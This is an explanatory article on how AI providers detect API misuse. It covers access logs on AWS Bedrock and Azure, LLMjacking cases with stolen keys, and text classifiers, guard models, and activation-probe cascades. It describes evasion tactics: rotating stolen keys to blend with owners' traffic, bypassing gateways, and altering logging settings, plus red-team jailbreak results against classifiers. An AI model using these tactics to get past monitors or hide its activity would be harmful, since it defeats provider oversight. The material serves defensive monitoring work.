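# Detecting misuse of AI model outputs from platform and model-level signals

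## What each party can see of a model call

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a buyer's software send text to a model and get an answer back. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run many of the same models on their own machines and sell access too. Most buyers want help with ordinary work, but a few use the answers to defraud people or break into computers. The companies that serve the models try to catch these buyers.

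Misuse is any use of a model that causes harm, prepares for it, or breaks the rules of the provider (the company that serves the model). It can include authorised calls, which are API requests that a party sends with its own valid credential and within its own permissions. For example, a fraudster who signs up and pays for access can make authorised calls. Calls made with a stolen key that still works are valid but not authorised.

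Providers have two kinds of evidence. Platform-level signals are evidence about access, such as the account, the key, the network address, the payment, the time and volume of requests, the choice of model, and changes to settings. Model-level signals come from the exchange itself. They can come from the prompt, the answer, the reasoning that some models write before they answer, the model's requests to use outside tools, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally to produce each word.

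### From the key to the answer

Suppose a travel agency has built a chat assistant for its website, and a visitor asks how to change a flight. The agency's server sends the question to the provider as part of a larger request that specifies which model to use. The server puts a system prompt before the visitor's message, giving the model the agency's standing instructions ("answer only questions about bookings"). It also attaches the agency's API key, a long secret string that serves as a password.

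The provider first looks up the account behind the key, confirms that the account may use this model and has not used up its quota, and gives the request an identifier. OpenAI asks customers to include these identifiers when they report a fault, and Microsoft's abuse reviewers use them to retrieve individual exchanges.

Nothing reads the text before this point. Microsoft's service scores prompts and answers for harmful content in real time and filters them at set thresholds. The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. During this process, the activations exist on the machine running the model. The company operating that machine could read them, but they are lost when the answer is finished unless the company saves them. If the answer requires looking up a booking, the model usually returns a structured request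 for the lookup. The agency's server looks up the booking and sends the result back in a new call.

The model itself does not store prompts or answers between calls. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless in this sense. When the visitor asks a second question, the agency's software or a storage feature of the service has to send the first one again. An account's past requests survive only in logs, so what each party can see of them later depends on who keeps those logs and for how long.

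### The records a call leaves

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes a sample of the access record that a customer gets for one call. The record lists the user name, account number, access key ID, time to the second, network address, region, model and request identifier. It also identifies the software that sent the request, a standard Amazon library for Python running on a Mac. The model in the sample generates images, but the record contains neither the user's prompt nor the resulting image. When a customer has the answer streamed piece by piece, AWS adds a second event with the token counts, which in its example are 18,694 in and 356 out. AWS warns that counting both events as calls will overstate the volume.

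An investigator with only that record could not tell a birthday card from a forged passport. A harmful call has no platform-level trace when the log has an entry for it but nothing in that entry distinguishes it from legitimate use. Missing entries are a separate problem, caused by how the logging was set up.

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes an optional log that gives customers a fuller record, with the whole request, the whole response, the token counts and the caller's identity. The log is off by default and captures calls through only one of Bedrock's entry points. A customer that never turned it on might learn that its key made 40,000 calls overnight but be unable to read any of them.

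A model's developer sees the most when customers call the model through the developer's own service, because the same company then makes and runs the model. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts, responses and the scores its classifiers gave them. OpenAI treats account details, billing and usage statistics as a separate class, "system data", which contains no customer text. Some customers have agreements that keep their text out of the abuse logs.

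When a customer calls a model through a cloud host, the text stops at the host instead of reaching the model's developer. Microsoft states that prompts and answers on its service are not available to OpenAI, even when the model is OpenAI's. What Amazon Bedrock stores depends on the model. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores traffic to most OpenAI models only when a classifier has flagged it, but stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days. AWS staff may read flagged Claude traffic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic receives any of this traffic. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, AWS's *Data retention* says that Bedrock keeps no text, whatever mode the customer chooses.

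The terms that determine who can read a call's text can change within months, even for the same model on the same host. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. By November, AWS had relabelled that setting "legacy" and did the reviewing itself. Using more than one host also limits what each company's investigators can see. If a person uses OpenAI's own API on Monday and Microsoft's version on Tuesday, each company has half of the text, and OpenAI cannot read Microsoft's half.

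The customer that built the application knows the least about the model and the most about the people using it. The travel agency knows which visitor logged in, from where, and what happened after the answer appeared. The provider sees only one API key, which one person or a hundred thousand may be using. OpenAI tries to tell these users apart with a "safety identifier", a stable string that the customer sends with each request to mark which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to hash the user's name or email address first, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and the identifier does not carry over from one API or session to another unless the customer sends it again. Microsoft's report on potentially abusive users also relies on what customers choose to send.

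### Alerts and the two ways they go wrong

A log is a stored record that may never be read. An alert is a message that software sends when something in a log or in live traffic meets a rule. Amazon's security service GuardDuty, for instance, checks Bedrock's access records for suspicious activity, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing the content filters. Each alert includes the identity that invoked the model, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*.

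Many rules rest on a score. A classifier is a model that reads text and scores how likely it is to belong to a harmful category, and the threshold is the score at which the provider does something about it. Where to put the threshold is a choice between two kinds of mistake, which a table of invented counts makes easy to see:

| | Requests | Flagged at a low threshold | Flagged at a high threshold |
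|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 100,100 | 1,080 | 150 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, which at the low threshold is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Still, 1,000 of the 1,080 alerts are wrong, so a reviewer who opens one has about a 7% chance of finding misuse. The chance is low because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse, is only about one in a thousand here. At the high threshold, a third of the alerts are right, but the monitor misses half of the misuse.

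Error rates also depend on whether the provider counts requests or accounts. Per request, the high threshold has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the monitor's errors were independent, an account that sent five harmful requests would trigger at least one alert with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and an innocent account that sent a thousand requests would do so with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that misses a phrasing once will probably miss it again, and a hospital or a security firm will trigger false alerts every day. Even so, these figures are a good reason not to ban an account over a single flag.

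### From a flag to a ban

According to Microsoft, classifiers score each prompt and answer for type and severity of harm. A second system then checks the customer's pattern of use for how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether it is increasing, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) count as a sign of intent. Microsoft may then sample the flagged exchanges for review, by default with another AI model. An employee may look at them if the automated review's confidence is too low or the review is out of service, but needs a manager's approval for the access and works from a locked-down computer.

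If the review confirms abuse above a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may lose access if it does neither.

OpenAI has a more mechanical procedure for its API. It introduced the procedure with GPT-5 and currently applies it to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI sorts requests into risk levels, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, so that the user sees none of the answer if it fails them. If the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user without blocking the others, though it says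 it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

Human review is more visible in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend a single end user after human review and warnings, but an entire organisation may lose access if it sends no user identifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate security research. Customers can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice that an extra check is running does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. For ChatGPT, its consumer product, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged conversation and its surrounding context, then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user.

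These accounts come from the companies themselves and give the order of the steps but no thresholds, recall or false-positive rates, so an outsider cannot fill in the table above with real numbers for either company.

Some cases start with a tip instead of a flag. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources, along with the company's own detection tools, as starting points for investigations. Anthropic's investigators work out what the actor was doing, try to identify the actor, and ban the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in which the company followed a lead from WhatsApp and ultimately cut off a scam operation based in Cambodia.

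### Four test cases

Monitoring faces quite different problems depending on who is calling and what they ask for. Four invented cases cover most of the range.

In the first case, an employee of a software firm publishes code that contains the firm's API key, and a stranger finds the key and starts sending requests. To work out who is using the key, the investigator needs to know the firm's usual addresses, hours, models and volumes, and needs the firm to say whether the calls were its own. The text of the calls may not help, since the thief may just want free computing. OpenAI responds to suspected break-ins of this sort with a security restriction, which is separate from a suspension for harmful use, and tells the account's owner to replace any exposed keys.

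In the second case, which involves no theft, a customer with a valid card and regular habits asks outright for a program that will encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The investigator needs to read the text and know whether the model complied or refused. The customer's identity also matters, because security firms write such programs to test defences. OpenAI runs an approval scheme for cybersecurity work, so the investigator also needs to know whether this customer is in it and whether the request fits what OpenAI approved.

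A more patient customer might spread a plan over several requests. Someone who wants to break into a company's network could ask for a tool that lists the machines on a network, ask a week later for help reading its output, and then use a second account to ask for a script that tries a list of passwords. A network administrator might send any of these requests, so to see the plan, an investigator has to know that one person sent all three and in what order. That is possible only if the earlier requests have been kept. OpenAI makes the same point about ChatGPT conversations, where a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies keeping at least 30 days of traffic to the company's most capable models on the grounds that some misuse "only become[s] detectable across many requests". If traffic were kept for only 30 days, the first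 requests in a three-month plan would be deleted before the last ones were sent.

In the last case, staff at a registered business are cheating clients out of their savings, and they use an assistant to write to those clients in five languages. The business pays its bills, its system prompt is ordinary, and the staff ask only for polite, clear messages, which the model writes. Something similar happens in practice. OpenAI (2025) reported that malicious users it had disrupted generally made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably put the results to harmful use elsewhere. An investigator would need to know what happens after the answer leaves the API: who receives the messages, what those people lose, and what the business actually does.

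## What platform logs reveal

Cloud services keep two easily confused kinds of log. An administrative audit log records changes to the service, such as creating a key, switching off a filter or deleting another log. An invocation log records calls to the model, with or without the text of prompts and responses. Someone who steals access and only runs the model changes no settings, so the administrative audit log could contain no record of the theft.

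### What Amazon and Microsoft record

On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS audit log, CloudTrail, also records ordinary model calls made through Bedrock's older endpoint, bedrock-runtime. AWS classes these calls as "management events", which CloudTrail logs by default, but the entries don't include the prompt or the answer.

CloudTrail's defaults are different on the newer entry point, bedrock-mantle. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, model calls there count as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log unless the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. CloudTrail does log requests for the list of available models by default. A thief could use a stolen key to list the models and then run one of them ten thousand times, and the default log would show only the list request. AWS also warns that searches written for the older entry point will not find activity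 on the newer one.

Bedrock's optional invocation log records the full text, but it works only on the older entry point, and the log format AWS publishes has no field for the network address. CloudTrail records the address but not the text, so an investigator who wants both has to match the two logs by request identifier.

CloudTrail can record a content filter's result without recording the text the filter checked. One sample event from AWS shows that a customer's filter blocked a prompt for violence with high confidence, but it doesn't include the prompt. These are also data events, so the customer has to turn on logging for them.

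Microsoft's cloud, Azure, records administrative actions in an activity log and calls in resource logs. Azure generates the resource logs automatically, but customers must route them to storage before they can save or search them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. One category of resource log, called RequestResponse, records details of a call but not the text of the conversation. A sample entry in Graeber's *Artificial authentication*, an analysis for the security company Red Canary, gives the model, the duration, an address with its last part masked, a request length of 72 and a response length of 339. A matching entry from a second log shows that the 72 characters consisted of the user's message, "Hello!", and formatting.

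The second log came from a gateway, a server that the customer places in front of the model to relay calls. Microsoft's *Implement advanced monitoring for Azure OpenAI through a gateway* suggests one for customers who need to audit inputs and outputs, since Azure OpenAI does not log them. The gateway also captures the full address. It can also be set to record the text, and Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* gives a limit of 2 MB for each message. Microsoft (2025) announced a setting that lets its compliance product, Purview, store prompts and responses, with a worldwide rollout from May 2026. This setting is also off until an administrator turns it on.

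| Log | On by default? | What it holds about a call | Prompt and answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail, older Bedrock entry point | Yes | Caller, access key, address, software, model, time | No |
| CloudTrail, newer Bedrock entry point | Only for administrative calls, such as listing models | The same, plus whether the caller used a bearer token (the form an API key takes) | No |
| Bedrock invocation log | No | Caller, model, token counts, any tags the caller adds | Yes, for the older entry point |
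| Azure resource log | Azure generates it, but the customer must arrange to keep it | Operation, model, lengths, duration, partly masked address, identity if the caller logged in | No |
| Azure gateway log | No | Full address, token counts, model | If the customer chooses |

A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. A thief who has the Azure key itself can send requests straight to the model, unless the customer has restricted which networks may connect. If the thief bypasses the gateway, the customer has only the lengths of the thief's requests, even though the gateway logs the full text of requests from the customer's own staff.

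All of these logs belong to the customer, and the provider may hold text that the customer never logged.

### What a key identifies

An API key works for anyone who sends it. If ten developers and an outsider use the same key, the log shows the same credential for all eleven. The provider knows which account holder to bill, but the account holder may not be the person who made the call.

Azure accepts either a key or a login through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Graeber explains that a login always puts an identity number in the log, whereas a key leaves that field empty. An Azure key, a string of 32 characters, also lasts longer than a login because it works until someone regenerates it, so Graeber expects thieves to prefer keys. The user name in an AWS access record does not prove who made the request, since a thief with that user's key would appear under the same name.

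With identity-based login, an investigator can look up the identity number in the sign-in records to see when and from where that person logged in. If everyone at a firm normally logs in this way, a call with an empty identity field is also worth checking, because it was made with only a key.

Thieves can also steal logins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who set up websites offering cheap access to several AI models. The sites' software, often disguised as a popular tool such as Claude Code, collected the API keys and session tokens of anyone who installed it. A session token stands in for a completed login, so its holder can act as the victim without knowing the password.

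Many identities also belong to programs, such as the travel agency's chat assistant, so even a login may not show which visitor typed the prompt. *Building Security Observability Into Your Code* (Singh and Nagdev, 2025) advises Azure customers to attach the end user's identifier, address and application name to each call. In its example, a security alert without these fields shows only the resource, time and severity, while the same alert with them lets a security team see which user to investigate. But the fields are optional, like OpenAI's safety identifier, and a misspelled field name produces no error, so a developer may believe for months that the application is sending them when it isn't. A thief who calls the model directly can also omit or fake them.

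### Signals and their innocent explanations

Every signal of a stolen key or a fraudulent account also has an everyday explanation. Investigators usually have to ask the owner, or wait until several signals suggest the same explanation, before they can tell theft or fraud from ordinary use.

A key previously used only from Dublin and now used from São Paulo may have been stolen. Its owner may also have moved a server, hired a contractor or turned on a VPN, which routes traffic through another location. Thieves can avoid this signal fairly easily. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against Storm-2139, a network that used stolen Azure keys, describes a tunnel into Azure with one end at an Amazon address in Virginia. Plenty of legitimate software also runs on Amazon's machines there. Azure also masks the last part of each address, which makes 256 neighbouring addresses look identical.

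A jump from 2,000 calls a day to 40,000 could come from a stolen key, a product launch, or a program stuck in a loop. Some thieves never cause a jump. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist's software searched public containers (packaged copies of programs) for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated among the ones that worked so that its traffic blended with the owners'. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 calls a day spread evenly over 50 keys would add 100 calls to each, a 1% rise for an owner who normally makes 10,000.

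Someone with an unfamiliar API key may first check what it gives access to. On Azure, Graeber distinguishes a request for the models available to the account from a request for its deployments, which are the copies of models the customer has set up. Attackers have used the deployments request in real cases. New developers and tools that fill drop-down menus with model names also make both requests. The deployments request is the better clue because it exists only in an old version of the API, which a firm's current software may never use. Thieves who already know which model they want can skip both requests.

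Changes to logging settings are rarer and more worrying. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a rule that raises an alert when anyone deletes or overwrites the settings of Bedrock's invocation log. An intruder could use either change to keep records from every detector that relies on the log's contents. Overwriting is harder to notice because logging continues, but the records go somewhere nobody watches. An engineer might make the same change to cut storage costs or stop collecting customers' personal data, but then there should be a ticket or a colleague who knows about it. The intruder also needs permission to change settings, which a key that can only call models does not give.

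Payment details can link accounts that otherwise look separate. If twenty accounts share one card, they may belong to a banned user who keeps opening new accounts, or to a company that pays for all its teams centrally. A fraudster can avoid being linked this way by using a different card for each account. One criminal in Anthropic's report ran an online shop that sold stolen card records with the cardholders' personal details, so a buyer could set up each new account with a different card and matching details.

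Accounts may also share an address because they all use the same proxy, a server that forwards traffic under its own address. Universities and large companies route thousands of honest users this way. Proxy resellers, which sell model access through pools of accounts, also route their customers through proxies. According to Anthropic, some resellers add stolen keys to the pool and replace each one when its quota runs out. Resellers have a mix of customers, many of whom probably just want a discount, so a provider that identifies a reseller still does not know who the customers are or what they want.

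A fraudster can also give every account a different IP address. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that ran what the company calls a fraud account factory. The group used residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections, and had bots fill in sign-up forms, solve CAPTCHAs, and complete identity checks. It targeted currency exchanges and marketplaces, but AI companies' sign-up pages rely on much the same checks.

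### The stolen key, step by step

Suppose the software firm whose key ended up in published code uses Azure, keeps its resource logs, and makes about 2,000 calls each weekday from a server in Dublin, always to the same model. On Saturday at 2:10 a.m., the log shows a successful request from a range of IP addresses in Brazil for the list of models. A minute later, it shows a request for the firm's deployments, using an API version the firm's software has never used. By noon, the log has 9,000 chat requests from the same range.

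The investigator first asks the firm's staff about the calls, since a contractor in Brazil running a weekend test would produce much of the same pattern. Nobody recognises the traffic. The identity field is empty, but it is also empty for the firm's own calls because the firm's software uses a key, so the field cannot separate the thief's calls from the firm's. The investigator has to separate them by address, hour and API version, which works here because the thief was careless about all three.

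The investigator next needs to find out what else the thief did. Graeber points out that an Azure key lets its holder chat, download training files, upload new ones, and create or delete deployments. Each action has its own operation name in the log, so the investigator can search for each separately. If the thief downloaded the firm's training data, the firm may have to tell its own clients, which would be much more serious than the bill.

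To find the leak, the investigator searches public code for the key and checks Azure's activity log for anyone who displayed the firm's keys. Graeber proposes another check for firms that keep the key in a digital vault. The vault logs each retrieval, so a call with no retrieval in the previous two minutes or so suggests that someone is using a copy of the key. This works only if the firm's programs retrieve the key for every call, because a program that keeps it in memory would trigger false alarms.

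The firm replaces the key, and the requests from Brazil start to fail. That ends the theft if the published code was the only leak. But in the scheme with the fake AI tools, the malware stayed on the victim's machine and, Anthropic reports, kept sending new credentials to the thieves after the victim had reset the old ones.

By now the investigator knows roughly how many calls the thief made, to which model and at what cost. The key leaked by Saturday at the latest, though someone making fewer calls might have had it for weeks. The only clue to the thief's identity in the log is an address, which may belong to a proxy. The log records the lengths of the 9,000 prompts and answers but not their text, so the investigator can't tell whether the long answers are chapters of a fantasy novel or pages for a fake bank. Microsoft may have some of the text if its classifiers flagged any of it.

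A thief who had broken into the firm's network and made the calls from the firm's own server would have been much harder to find, because the address would also have matched, leaving only volume and timing as evidence.

### Published cases

LLMjacking is security researchers' term for stealing access to large language models (LLMs). Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* defines it as hijacking these models by stealing API keys. The key's owner pays for the thief's use and may also have to explain to the provider why its account produced illegal material.

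Graeber's study explains how to spot hijacked AI models in Azure's logs, with a search query for each action a thief might take. The queries for listing deployments or downloading training files return few results at most firms, so an intruder's activity is easy to notice. The chat query returns every successful chat request in the log, including legitimate ones, so it helps only if the investigator already has another reason to single out certain calls. As an example of what thieves do with hijacked models, Graeber cites research by the security firm Permiso on "dark roleplaying". The default Azure log would have shown the length of those conversations but not their text.

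In the Storm-2139 case, the content seems to have exposed the theft. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content, then found on investigating that the keys were stolen. ITPro reports that the thieves scraped them from public websites. But according to the complaint, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*, exactly how the defendants got all of the keys is unknown, though there appeared to be a pattern of systematic theft from several customers.

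The network relied on a reverse proxy, which added a stolen key to each user's request and forwarded the request to Azure. Azure therefore received a valid key belonging to a paying customer. CyberScoop reports that the operators sold this access to parties overseas. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. It alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. Some versions of the proxy also worked with models from Google and other companies, so Microsoft's logs covered only part of the network's activity.

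The complaint also describes seven of the network's users, all of whom came in through its stolen access. Four allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without consent. Microsoft says the other three did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. The access records of all seven may have looked much alike, so Microsoft presumably had to look at what they made to tell the two groups apart.

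The case of the stolen key that lasted about three weeks comes from Anthropic's investigation of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to publish it. During their break-ins, they took one target's AI keys from its software vendors. A company in this position could search its own network thoroughly and find no intruder, because the theft happened at a vendor.

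The thieves then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform, continue an earlier attack on a nonprofit, and work on the stolen-card shop. Anthropic later banned the accounts associated with the group, but did not say in its description of the case which signal first revealed that the key was stolen. Three weeks is a long time for a stolen key to keep working, so either the thieves' traffic did not stand out from the owner's or nobody was comparing the two.

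Anthropic lists "cover" among the things a thief gains from a stolen key, along with resale value and free computing, because the platform logs the thief's calls under the owner's name. The owner's access records would have shown three weeks of these calls. Their sizes and times would have barely helped distinguish breaking into a retailer from building a shop's website, since both involve long sessions of writing and running code. Anthropic can describe the victims in detail probably because it could read the exchanges.

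### The other three test cases

If a customer asks outright for ransomware but uses a personal key from the usual address, pays with a valid card, and makes the usual number of calls, none of the signals in this section appears. The log entry looks like one for any other code request. On Azure, the request might increase the count of calls that Microsoft's content filter flagged as harmful, which customers can break down by category and severity. This count appears on the same dashboard as the token counts, but the filter has to analyze the text to produce it.

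Platform records are more useful when a customer splits an attack on a company's network across several requests and two accounts. A rule that links accounts with a shared card or address could connect the two, which reading a single prompt could not do. But the rule would also link married couples, flatmates and people in the same small office, and the log would still contain only three calls of ordinary size, one of them a week after the first. If the customer uses a second card and signs up through a residential proxy, nothing in the access records connects the accounts.

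The business that cheats its clients out of their savings has no reason to hide its access. Its staff work from the registered office during office hours, and its usage grows slowly as it finds more clients. If it also followed all the security advice above, giving every employee a separate login, keeping the key in a vault and leaving the logging settings unchanged, the provider would know which employee requested each message and that the employee had permission to do so.

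## What monitors read in the text and inside the model

If a customer's access records look ordinary, the provider has to examine the customer's exchanges with the model to catch misuse. It can run a monitor on the text or on the model's activations.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

A text monitor starts with a written policy. A rule such as "no malware" is too vague, because it could also cover a teacher explaining how an old virus spread. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Reflection AI, classifies each technique separately. It treats developing a security patch as always harmless and releasing a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) as always harmful. Scanning a network counts as harmful only if the purpose is malicious.

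The monitor's developer then needs examples labelled under that policy. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless examples but few harmful ones, so developers often have another model write more. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, named after the "constitution", or list of rules, from which a model generates the training examples. Harmless examples that look harmful are especially useful. The Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used examples such as requests to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

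Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then chooses a threshold, often by running the classifier on ordinary conversations and deciding how many it may interrupt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its newer system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This limits false alarms in advance, but the developer finds out only afterwards how much misuse the classifier catches.

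When a score crosses the threshold, the provider can refuse the request, cut off the answer, or log the exchange for review. Blocking works only if the score arrives before the user has the answer. The provider can log an exchange later, and can accept more false alarms when it does, because logging doesn't interrupt anyone.

Anthropic's original system, from 2025, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier did not see the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words that the prompt had defined. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context.

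Red-teamers (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested both designs by trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but this is a rough estimate because it rests on only two successful attacks. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

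### Small classifiers, guard models and judges

The text monitors that use the least compute may do little more than recognise a topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first filter for biology only checks whether content relates to biology, and sends any that does to a check that uses more compute.

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to apply a safety policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's exchange classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku, a small model in the Claude family. A judge is a large general-purpose model that receives the policy in its prompt. Alfano and colleagues gave their judges 42 detailed rules and asked for a score from 0 to 100. A provider can change a judge's policy by editing the prompt, whereas changing a guard model's policy may require new examples and more training.

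| Monitor | What it reads | Extra computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Prompt or answer, sometimes only for its topic | Little | Little |
| Guard model | Prompt, answer or both | 23% in Anthropic's 2025 system | Can check an answer in batches as the model writes it |
| Large model as judge | The whole exchange, with the policy | Can equal the cost of the monitored model | Usually waits for a finished passage |
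| Activation probe | The monitored model's internal numbers | Very little | Can score every token as the model produces it |

Kramár and colleagues point out that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. A provider whose traffic is almost all harmless would spend most of that extra money checking harmless interactions.

### Cascades

A cascade saves money by giving all traffic to a cheap monitor, which passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The first monitor can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check that users don't notice.

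In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second-stage classifier on everything takes 100 units of compute, the first stage takes about 33 and the second about 10, for a total of 43. Because the first stage accounted for most of that total, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 5.5 units, an eighth of 43, which matches the saving they report.

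Misuse that the first monitor misses never reaches the second. If the first monitor passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, less than either monitor's rate. Developers therefore set the first monitor's threshold low. Anthropic set its threshold so that the first monitor flagged the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection.

Google's cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a low threshold and as harmful if it is above a high one. A large model decides only the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that the cascade made fewer weighted errors than their large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than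 the gain in accuracy. By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers.

### How an activation probe works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. In Beam, Reflection AI's model, each list contains 5,120 numbers. The model uses them to work out the next token, so they hold information about the text so far, possibly including whether it concerns an attack. A probe is a small classifier that looks for this information in the numbers. In its simplest form, it computes a score for each token:

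score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the token's list of activations, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The term b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the model itself.

Suppose h had only three numbers, with w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −3. A token with activations (3, 0, 1) gives w·h = 5, so the raw score w·h + b is 2 and the final score σ(2) is about 0.88. A token with activations (1, −2, 0) gives w·h = 0, so the raw score is −3 and the final score is about 0.05. The probe rates the first token as probably part of something harmful and the second as almost certainly not.

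A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed h. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is difficult because a label often covers a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token. For example, two exchanges might open with the same harmless chemistry question, but one stays harmless and the other turns to making a weapon. If training counted every token equally, the shared opening would be labeled "harmful" once and "harmless" once, and the probe would learn to score it 0.5.

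Anthropic's solution weights each token's error in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the token's raw score averaged with its neighbours' scores, and τ controls how sharply the weight rises. Tokens with very negative scores hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which suits a system that cuts off the answer at the first flag.

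### From token scores to one verdict

A probe may produce thousands of scores for an exchange, but the provider needs one decision. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt ask for something harmful and have raw scores of 2, while the other 980 have scores of −4. The average is −3.88, which σ converts to about 0.02, so a monitor that averages the whole prompt would miss the request. A monitor that takes the highest score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which one token scored 2 and the rest scored −4. Averaging each run of ten tokens and taking the highest average avoids both mistakes, because the harmful passage still scores 2 while the harmless prompt scores −3.4.

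In Google's tests, a probe's accuracy depended heavily on how it combined scores across tokens. Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests in prompts full of computer code, up to about a million tokens long. A probe that averaged all the tokens missed 99% of the requests. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but flagged 82% of harmless prompts of similar length. The design they selected takes weighted averages over runs of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

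Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens during training. In deployment it uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens. If the average crosses the threshold at any point, the probe sends the exchange to a second stage, which combines the raw scores of the probe and a text classifier, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. A probe and a text classifier agreed less often in how they ranked attacks than two text classifiers did.

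### Anthropic's and Google's results

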